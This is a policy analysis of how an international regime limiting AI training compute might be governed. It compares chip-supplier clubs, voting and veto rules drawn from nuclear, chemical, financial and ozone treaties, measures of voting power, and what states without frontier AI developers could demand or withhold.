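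The G7 has more experience of turning informal agreements into rules, since it created the FATF. On AI, it has so far produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers, adopted in 2023. At its June 2026 summit, the heads of AI companies called for collaboration on regulation (Nusca, 2026, *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit*).

National AI safety institutes formed a network in 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. The institutes test models together and compare methods. That work could supply the technical standards for a club, but the network cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model.

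| Grouping | What it does | Binding power |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Coordinates supply chains and investment | None |
| G7 | Agrees voluntary principles for developers | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Runs joint tests and develops methods | None |
| US export controls, for comparison | License or ban sales of chips and technology | Legally binding on companies, including many abroad |

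### China's own chips

A club's leverage over China depends on how much of the computing power it withholds China could not replace. That share falls as Chinese chipmakers expand, and an embargo guarantees them a domestic market. The loss of leverage will probably be modest for the next year or two, since Huawei still makes only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. It could be large by 2030, although access to foreign memory chips may still limit Chinese production.

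The club also has to offer China something, since the United States already denies it the best chips. Belfield argues that the Secure Chips Agreement would be less hostile than current policy because it gives China a way to regain access. The agreement's terms do offer this, but Beijing would have to believe that Washington would sell its main rival the hardware it needs to catch up. The H200 sales that Trump allowed gave the United States something to withdraw, but they also helped China build the computing power that a club would want to limit.

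### The leading member

The United States would have the most influence in a chip club and the least to fear from it. The FATF shows how this can happen even in a club with regular peer review. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating for identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF did not put it on the grey list. Even if it had, foreign banks would have found it hard to avoid the United States because they need dollars. Congress passed a law on company ownership in 2021, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the law's reporting requirement.

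Critics already see a double standard in American chip policy. Pablo Chavez, a technology policy specialist whom Cytera quotes, describes it as "discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington."

The other suppliers have leverage over the United States, especially Taiwan through its chip factories and South Korea through its memory chips. In principle, both could demand that the United States accept a training cap too. But both rely on American military protection, and the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers depend on American components and customers. The suppliers could perhaps use their leverage to get a say in the rules, but they are unlikely to use it to punish the United States for a breach.

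### A rival club in Shanghai

Countries that dislike the terms of an American club may look for another. On 16 July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system.

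China presents the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as compatible with the UN. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that every nation "needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). By contrast, Brussels Report (2026) describes American officials' plans to shape a US alternative to initiatives such as the UN's Global Digital Compact.

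WAICO's published aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. They include no limits on training AI models and no penalties. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, which would be useful but would not replace a data centre full of Nvidia chips. China has few advanced chips to spare for other members because its own developers are short of computing power.

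For now, governments don't have to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. Kazakhstan helped to found WAICO weeks after Brussels Report listed it among the new participants in Pax Silica. Indonesia and Brazil have more reason to turn to China, because both joined WAICO in July and have needed American licences for advanced chips since November. If China began to export large numbers of chips on easier terms, governments could replace more of what an American-led club withheld. The club would then have to relax its conditions or offer governments more to stay.

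## Seats, votes and vetoes in a governing council

The members of a compute regime have to decide how many votes each of them gets, whether the UN or a club of states hosts it. Either kind of body can adopt rules that favour powerful states or rules that treat all members equally.

| Host | Rules that follow equality | Rules that follow power |
|---|---|---|
| UN or a body linked to it | General Assembly: one vote each and no veto | Security Council: five vetoes. International Monetary Fund (IMF): votes in proportion to economic weight |
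| Club | COCOM: every member could block a sale | International Energy Agency, a group of oil-importing countries: extra votes for large oil consumers |

A government that distrusts the UN because small states might outvote it could accept a UN agency with weighted votes, and one that distrusts an American-led club might join if it had a veto over the club's decisions.

### Reserved seats in the nuclear and chemical agencies

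The mildest way to recognise power is to guarantee some states a seat. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of the statute's eight regions has no state among the ten, the board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The annual conference of all members elects the other 22, with quotas for each region. Each state on the board has one vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority of those voting. These rules keep the United States on the board but allow other members to outvote it. In September 2026, the board referred Iran to the Security Council although Russia and China both voted against the referral.

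Twelve governments drafted these rules in Washington in 1956, and others attacked the draft. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, found in the agency's archives that Burma feared a "monopoly" by a few countries and that India warned of a "colonial situation" in the atomic age. Egypt argued that countries claiming to be the most advanced should have to prove it. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, replied that the agency could not exist without the producers and that they deserved guaranteed seats. So the first board had two seats for uranium producers, which Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal took in turn. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could make Belgium's argument about chips today.

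According to South Africa, the drafters had informally agreed that Africa and the Middle East would get one of the three elected seats not tied to any region. In 1957 the conference elected Egypt to the region's guaranteed seat but rejected Morocco for the extra one. Members agreed in 1961 to add two seats and write the regional shares into the statute, but the same conference again failed to elect an African country. As a stopgap, the board let Ghana and Tunisia attend without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". States with little computing power would be wise to get any promise of seats written into the treaty.

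Written rules are hard to update. Changing the IAEA's board requires a two-thirds vote at its conference and then ratification by two thirds of all members. An amendment to give China a seat took from 1984 to 1990. Members adopted another in 1999 to enlarge the board, and it was still not in force in 2026. The list of leading AI states could change several times in 27 years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention ties seats to industry instead of technical standing. Its *Article VIII* creates a council of 41 states, which regional groups choose for two-year terms. Sixteen seats go "as a rule" to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions, as measured by published data. Relying on published data answers Egypt's demand for proof, but a compute agency would have trouble doing the same while Chinese operators publish so little about their data centres.

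The Chemical Weapons Convention requires two thirds of all council members, or 28 votes, for decisions of substance, so the 16 industrial states could block any of them if they voted together. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA's referral of Iran got 23 votes on a board of 35, one short of the 24 it would have needed under the convention's rule.

### Votes by quota at the IMF

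The IMF, which lends to countries in financial difficulty, allocates votes among its 191 members mostly by quota. A member's quota roughly reflects the size of its economy and also determines what it pays in and how much it can borrow. The United States has 16.49% of the votes, Japan 6.14% and China 6.08%.

Ordinary decisions need half the votes cast, but some need 70% or 85% of all votes (IMF, 2016). Changing quotas, selling gold and expelling a member need 85%, so the United States can block them alone. Suspending a member's voting rights needs 70%, so the United States can block it only with other members' help. The American veto comes from the country's share of the votes rather than an explicit rule, and would disappear if that share fell to 15%. China, India, Russia and Brazil together hold 13.52%, which is too little to block an 85% decision without other members.

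The United States is unlikely to lose its IMF veto soon. Changing the quota formula itself requires 85% of the votes, so the countries that would lose votes can block it (Boston University, 2025). Boston University also calculates that if the IMF redistributed all quotas strictly by the present formula, the American share would fall to 13.99% and China's would more than double to 13.84%. It calls this option a "non-starter" in current negotiations. In September 2026 the finance ministers of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, again asked for a stronger voice for emerging economies (Al-Monitor, *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions*, 2026).

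An AI council could weight votes by compute in the same way. States would then have a reason to declare all their chips, since hidden ones would earn no votes. But they would also have a reason to build more data centres, even though the regime is meant to encourage restraint. Weighting votes by what each state pays towards inspections would avoid this. In a 2007 model of the IMF, summarised in Petróczy's (2025) study of its voting rules, Blomberg and Broz argue that rich countries contribute more willingly when their money buys votes. The United States could still buy the largest share of votes.

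### Double majorities under the Montreal Protocol

A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts, usually one of states and one of something else. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has used two versions. In the original text, UNEP's *Article 2*, members could tighten the limits on a chemical by a two-thirds vote if the states in favour also accounted for at least half of total consumption, so neither a few large users nor many small ones could tighten the limits alone.

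Members later replaced the consumption test, and the current version of UNEP's *Article 2* requires two thirds of those voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. In both versions, members must first try to reach consensus. A decision to tighten a limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments. It normally takes effect six months after notification. Controls on additional chemicals go through a slower amendment procedure.

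This is probably the best precedent for adjusting a training threshold, but its voting rules could create vetoes if applied to compute. No single country accounted for half of consumption in 1987, whereas the United States has well over half of the world's compute, so a 50% compute test would give it a veto. Requiring separate majorities of frontier states and other states could give both the United States and China a veto, because if they are the only two frontier states, a majority of that group requires both. If the group had ten states, the others could outvote either of them.

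### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to remove a veto came at the start of the nuclear age. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped, proposed that an international authority should control dangerous nuclear work, but it avoided the question of the veto. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators, which Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes as going much further than the original report.

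In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed an authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activity and license the rest. He listed five offences, from possessing a bomb illegally to interfering with the authority's work. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block a penalty, and Baruch said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

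Baruch estimated that a state which seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He argued that this left too little time for a long debate about the response. His argument applies more strongly to a training run that lasts a month.

Time reported that delegates applauded warmly but that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. A telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946) summarised it as a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Gromyko's plan put disarmament before control, whereas under Baruch's the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. Until then, other countries would open their uranium deposits and factories to the authority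 while the United States kept its monopoly.

The Soviet Union also had good reason to keep its veto. It was the only communist state among the five permanent members in 1946, and most other UN members leaned towards Washington, so a majority vote on punishment would usually have gone against Moscow. Mayhew recounts that Soviet delegates were still complaining in 1961 about the West's "automatic voting majority" on the IAEA's board. They wanted the board split equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries.

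The commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's archive, the Soviet Union officially objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The commission could only make recommendations, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have approved its work. The veto could be removed only with the consent of the states that held it.

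A softer clause might not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union was already rushing to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the introduction to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. A majority vote to punish the Soviet Union would in practice have been a vote to threaten war. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, China today is behind in the technology and outnumbered by the leader's allies, and it would probably object to the same two things.

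### How much a vote is worth

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a better measure. Imagine that members vote in favour of a proposal one after another, in a random order. At some point one member's vote turns a losing group into a winning one. The Shapley–Shubik index of a member is the share of all possible orders in which that member casts the deciding vote:

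φ(i) = sum of s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

where

- n is the number of members,
- the sum runs over every group of other members that would lose without member i and win with it, and
- s is the number of members in that group.

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Here s! counts the orders in which the members before member i could have voted, and (n − s − 1)! counts the possible orders for the members after i.

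In the Security Council, an elected member decides the outcome only if it casts the ninth vote needed, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members. There are 84 ways to choose those three, so its Shapley-Shubik index is 84 × 8! × 6! / 15!, or about 0.002. The ten elected members together have less than 0.02, and the five permanent members have about 0.196 each. By this measure, a permanent member is roughly a hundred times as powerful as an elected one. On the IAEA's board, where 35 members have equal votes, each has about 0.029.

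In a hypothetical AI council, four members, A, B, C and D, have 75, 15, 5 and 5 votes, based on their compute. A and B roughly resemble the United States and China. The last column shows how many of the 16 possible groups of members, including the empty one, could pass a proposal.

| Votes required | A (75) | B (15) | C (5) | D (5) | Groups that can pass a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
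| 80% | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 7 |
| 90% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Above 90% and up to 95% | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3 |
| Simple majority of votes, plus three of the four members | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4 |

Under simple majority rule, A decides every vote alone, and the other members' 25 votes have no effect. Under an 80% threshold, A needs one partner, and any of the other three will do. If the four members vote one after another, A casts the deciding vote in all of the 24 possible orders except the six in which it goes first. Because any partner is enough, B has no more power than C, despite having three times as many votes.

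If 90% of the votes are required, A and B must both agree, and once they do, no other member's vote affects the outcome. If the requirement is slightly higher, A and B also need the support of C or D. Small members should therefore care at least as much about the required majority as about how many votes they hold. The double majority in the last row gives them more power than any of the weighted rules, but under it B cannot block a proposal that A, C and D support.

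High voting thresholds also make deadlock more likely. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, examined the IMF's thresholds using a related measure of power, the Banzhaf index, which counts the winning groups that would lose if a given member left. Members' power would match their votes most closely if decisions needed about 58% of the votes. But only 26% of all possible groups of members could then pass a decision, compared with about half under a simple majority.

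### What the index misses

When IMF decisions need 85% of the votes, Petróczy finds that the United States, Japan and China have the same power on the Banzhaf index, 2.91%, although only the United States can block a decision alone. The index treats every possible group of members as equally likely. A random group rarely reaches 85% and has few votes to spare when it does, so even losing Japan would usually bring it below the threshold. In real negotiations most members often agree, and what matters is whether one holdout can block them.

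Members do not vote in random order either. If D depends on A for its defence and always votes with it, the two have 80 votes together, and A controls the council when decisions require 80%. Aleskerov and colleagues, whose work Petróczy reviews, tried to allow for such ties by adding countries' likely preferences to the calculation of voting power on the IMF's executive board. When decisions required 85% of the votes, the group of countries that the Netherlands represented came out as more powerful than the United States.

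Influence can also come from money and staff. In April 2002 the United States had one vote among many at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but it paid 22% of the budget. It accused the director-general, José Bustani, of mismanagement and wanted him removed. Bustani had been encouraging Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return. An AI agency that relied on American chips, engineers and intelligence would be open to the same pressure.

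The index measures power only among states that have already joined, so its most important omission is the option to stay out. B has no veto at a simple majority or at 80%, so A could use the council to cap B's training and exempt its own. China would be very unlikely to join on those terms. At 90% or above, B has a veto, and the council begins to resemble the two-member Executive Council in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, but with small votes for everyone else. A could also stay out and rely on export controls, so a workable voting rule has to give both A and B at least as much as each could get alone.

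### A director who can act first

A council that meets every few weeks could miss an entire training run. One solution is to let the head of the agency act first and have the council review the decision afterwards. Heads of existing agencies have little freedom to do this. The IAEA's statute, for example, places its director general under the board's authority and control.

When a member requests a challenge inspection, Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to check that the request is complete and then begin preparations. The agency's council can vote to stop the inspection, with the accuser and the accused excluded from the vote, but it may not delay the inspectors while it discusses the case. The director-general can act quickly but has little discretion, because another state makes the accusation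 and the treaty sets the response.

An AI director might need more discretion, for instance to suspend a training run after a power meter shows an undeclared workload. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, stopping a million of them for 30 days by mistake would waste about $1.4 billion. A government whose developer lost a month would also suspect that the director was helping its rival.

The rule for ending a suspension matters as much as the power to order one. Suppose the council needs 90% of the votes to act, so that either A or B can block a decision. If an order lapses unless the council confirms it, either state can free its own developer by withholding its vote until the order lapses. If the order stands until the council cancels it, A and B must both agree to lift it, and one could keep the other's developer idle indefinitely. Under the institute's draft treaty, emergency changes to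 a threshold lapse unless the council confirms them. A compromise would let a suspension run for a fixed period and allow one extension, by a majority of members other than the affected state. The director's power should probably cover pauses and inspections but not penalties, since a mistaken pause is easier to repair than a mistaken penalty.

### Different rules for different decisions

A council can use different voting rules for different decisions. The table compares four decisions by what happens if the council's members cannot agree.

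| Decision | Precedent | If members deadlock | A rule that might suit AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a limit | Montreal Protocol, 1987: two thirds of states voting, with two thirds of consumption, to cancel a scheduled cut | The stricter limit stays | Consent of the United States and China, plus most other members |
| Lower a limit | Montreal Protocol, 1987: two thirds of states voting, with half of consumption | The old limit stays and weakens as training becomes more efficient | Automatic reductions unless a large majority stops them |
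| Order an inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention: goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object | Inspectors go in | The same |
| Find a breach | IAEA: simple majority of those voting. Chemical Weapons Convention: two thirds of the council | No finding | Equal votes, without the accused state |

The 1987 Montreal Protocol made limits harder to loosen than to tighten. It scheduled a cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals to half of their 1986 level from July 1998. Under UNEP's text, members could cancel the cut only if the states in favour accounted for two thirds of consumption. A compute treaty could similarly lower its training threshold by a set fraction every year unless the council voted to stop. The United States and China would have to accept the schedule when they signed, but neither could then block each step. The drawback is that the schedule can be wrong. If training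 efficiency improved more slowly than the drafters expected, the falling limit would cover harmless models, and a single member might prevent a correction.

Inspections should be easier to approve than any other council action, because an unnecessary visit does far less harm than a missed breach. But a state could then make repeated requests to harass a rival or learn about its data centres. An annual limit on visits would help, and the council could charge the cost of abusive requests to the state that made them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

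Compute-weighted votes would be especially unsuitable for deciding whether a member has committed a breach. In a council where A holds 75 of 100 votes, B holds 15, and C and D share the other 10, either A or B could convict the other alone. If A were accused and excluded from the vote, B would hold 15 of the remaining 25 votes. If B were accused, A would hold 75 of the remaining 85. With equal votes, two of the three remaining members would have to agree, so a conviction would need support from C or D. They might be reluctant to vote against a country that supplies their chips or protects them.

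Inspectors can at least report the facts separately from the council's verdict. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the director-general sends the final report of a challenge inspection to every member state before the council decides whether it shows a violation. If an AI compute regime did the same, the United States or China could still block a finding against itself under some council voting rules, but it could not stop its rival from reading the report and resuming unrestrained training.

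## States without frontier developers: consent, benefits and bargaining power

Almost no country besides the United States and China has a developer at the frontier of AI. A voting system that satisfied those two could leave some 190 governments under rules they had little part in writing, although their citizens would share the risks. If a criminal used a model to design a virus, the outbreak would spread beyond the country that built the model.

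People who want a wider regime usually argue together that it is unjust to exclude those who bear a risk from decisions about it, that excluded states are less likely to comply, and that developers could move to those states. Each claim needs its own evidence, and they don't all justify the same thing.

### Who was missing in 2024

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of an expert body that advised the UN Secretary-General, compared membership of seven prominent AI initiatives in 2024. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none. The comparison excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which were open to every UN member. The 118 countries were missing from the smaller groups where rich countries did much of the early work, but they may have discussed AI elsewhere.

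Participation has grown since then. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, credits India and the African Union with an active role at that summit but finds that over 100 countries still had no meaningful voice. In July 2026, 163 countries sent delegations to the UN's Global Dialogue, and 29 signed up to China's new AI organisation in Shanghai. Most governments can now speak in at least one of these forums, but none of the forums can limit what a frontier developer does.

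### Evidence for the three claims

The claim of injustice rests on what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. A UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* similarly warns that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say".

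An episode in June 2026 showed how much other countries already depend on decisions in Washington. Anthropic had just extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment article *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026). Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the order.

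The all-affected principle does not lead to one vote per state, however. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If people should have a say because they are exposed to risk, votes should follow population, and China would gain more than almost any other state. Another difficulty, which the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007, is that who is affected depends on what gets decided, so the principle, taken strictly, gives nearly everybody a say in nearly everything. That is less of a problem for a technology that could harm people anywhere, but it still leaves open how a treaty should count votes.

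The evidence on compliance comes from other fields and is mixed. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 flu virus with the World Health Organization, because foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Governments took four years to agree on a system in which manufacturers give something in return for samples. Brazil has refused the IAEA's additional protocol partly because the nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed. But far more countries follow the Financial Action Task Force's standards than have a vote on them, because ignoring them is expensive. Excluded states seem to refuse unfair rules mainly when they have something others need or lose little by refusing.

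The claim that uncovered countries leave gaps has the most direct evidence. When the United States stopped sales of the best chips to China, Chinese companies rented them in Southeast Asia. In shipping, a similar shift has gone so far that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, largely because shipowners like their taxes and rules. Gaps are a reason to cover a country, but a supplier club could do that without the country's consent. Consent helps because local officials who want the rule to work will look harder for violations.

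### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known bargain between states that have a dangerous technology and states that don't is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise in Article II not to acquire them, and in Article III they accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no date.

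The non-nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have mostly kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine had them in 2026. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American protection also persuaded West Germany, Japan and South Korea not to build their own. Many members also wanted the treaty for their own security, because it kept their neighbours from getting the bomb.

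The promise to share civilian technology has been kept less consistently. The IAEA helps about 150 countries with nuclear medicine, farming and power, but suppliers have become much stricter about equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. They had some reason to, since the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries which received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes.

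The promise of disarmament has disappointed the non-nuclear states most. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but all five recognised nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals and China is enlarging its own. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear bombs, tried to enforce the promise at the International Court of Justice. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight on the case against Britain, and the court's president used a casting vote to dismiss it, on the ground that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began.

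The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. The non-nuclear states could use that decision as strong leverage, but they gave it up in 1995 by agreeing to an indefinite extension. In return they received new pledges, including a ban on nuclear tests and talks on a treaty to end production of material for bombs. The test ban is still not in force, and the talks have barely begun. States that accept an AI treaty would do better to insist on a fixed term, with renewal depending on whether the promised benefits have arrived.

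### Computing, models or money

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to adapt this model. It borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a moratorium on dangerous AI development. Governments that gave up the chance to train frontier models would want something in return, and three kinds of compensation seem possible.

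Computing is the closest equivalent to reactors. One percent of the world's AI compute is about 171,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost some $3 billion a year at the rental price assumed earlier. Dividing it equally among the 118 countries in the UN's count would give each about 1,450. That could run models for many hospitals and schools, but it could also complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 20 days, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban a run of that size. The donors could reduce this problem by offering computing through a monitored cloud service instead of shipping chips.

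Giving other states access to finished models would be cheaper for the frontier states, but the June cut-off showed how quickly one government can withdraw that access. Recipients could rely more on open-weight models because nobody can recall them, but that also makes it impossible to take them back from a terrorist group.

Revenue would be the most flexible payment, but legislatures in the frontier states would have to approve it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea suggests that approval could be difficult. It originally required companies that mined the deep seabed to share technology and revenue with developing countries, and President Reagan refused to sign it. The United States has still not joined, even though a 1994 agreement removed the compulsory technology transfer.

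### The Finland–Norway declaration

Finland and Norway gathered support in September 2026 for a statement that many governments without frontier developers could sign. The text is in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September. After saying that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, the signatories call for three things:

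- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
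- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The first signatories were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. By 25 September, 26 countries had signed, but not the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

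*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), a press report, describes the statement as a call for binding international oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the statement, and the signatories agree only to explore creating an institution. They propose no compute limit or penalties. If a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting. Of the four main chip suppliers outside the United States, only the Netherlands was among the first signatories.

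A follow-up in Paris on 9 November brought in Japan, France and Britain. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers among them committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use, which goes further than the September statement. Google and the Chinese developers did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. That seems fair, because it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

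### Limits as a way to keep others behind

Many governments worry more about depending on foreign AI than about losing control of it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that debates in middle powers and emerging economies are mostly about dependency, concentrated markets and subordination, and that rogue agents and engineered diseases often seem remote there. After the June cut-off, foreign reactions focused on America's "kill switch" rather than on what the models could do.

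To governments without frontier developers, a limit on training can look like a rule made by countries that already have what they want. India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on much the same grounds, and in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the nuclear order "apartheid". Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, sees a similar feeling in China, which missed the industrial revolution and does not intend to miss the AI revolution. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan told the UN it was too late to call for a halt, but that he suggested a framework convention and wanted any lasting arrangement to give all states a meaningful stake.

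The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A cap at 10^27 FLOP would hardly affect any country except the United States and China, since a run of that size would occupy about a third of all the chips outside those two countries for a month. It would even help the other countries, which could keep improving while the leaders waited. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would stop modest national projects. A rule that let countries keep their chips but not buy more would preserve the American lead.

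Even a high cap has a downside for countries that only use AI, because better and cheaper models would reach them later. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that pursued this strategy would want frontier models to keep improving.

### What these states could withhold

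States without frontier developers still control many things that the developers need.

| Asset | Main holders besides the United States and China | Weakness as leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines and their maintenance | Netherlands | The machines contain American parts |
| Chip fabrication and packaging | Taiwan | Taiwan depends on American arms |
| Advanced memory | South Korea | American troops help to defend the country |
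| Chipmaking tools and materials | Japan | The same |
| Large markets | European Union, India, Japan | Local businesses would lose the best models |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Gulf states, Canada, Norway | Most AI compute is in the United States |
| Minerals | Australia, Chile, Indonesia, Kazakhstan | China does much of the world's refining |

Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials for *Challenges to Chokepoints* and concluded that ASML, the only maker of the world's most advanced chip machines, gives the Netherlands little leverage in isolation, even though the Dutch position looks the strongest on paper. Events in June 2026 fit that conclusion. The Dutch trade minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington during a trip meant mainly to stop the MATCH Act, a US bill that would let Washington block sales and servicing of ASML's less advanced machines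 in China. Those machines account for about a fifth of the company's expected revenue, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*.

Minerals have helped some countries attract industry. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 and gained many smelters, mostly built with Chinese money, but this gave the country no influence over how China uses the metal.

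Using market access as leverage could work faster. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, urges every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre, 2026, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Governments could start by applying this rule to their own purchases. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services of all kinds, according to Brookings. A developer seeking some of that money might accept an outside audit but would be less likely to accept a tight cap on its most valuable research.

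Most published strategies would use these assets to secure access to AI rather than to slow it down. Winter-Levy finds that holding a supply-chain chokepoint is useful in almost every future. It is most useful if progress is fast and the best models are far ahead of the cheap ones, since Washington would then have the most reason to restrict access to the best models. Forethought, a research group, proposes that allies trade chips for guaranteed access and threaten to supply China instead if the United States refuses. Brookings warns that using supply positions to apply pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. Forethought's threat would also be hard to combine with a compute regime, because carrying it out would speed up China's AI development.

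### A coalition to restrain both powers

Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, would use the same leverage to restrain AI development. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. Miotti and co-authors have also designed a coalition of middle powers that could begin without either superpower.

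Members of the agreement would accept a verification system like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a non-member pursued more dangerous research, all members would jointly impose sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so that no country would have to confront a superpower alone.

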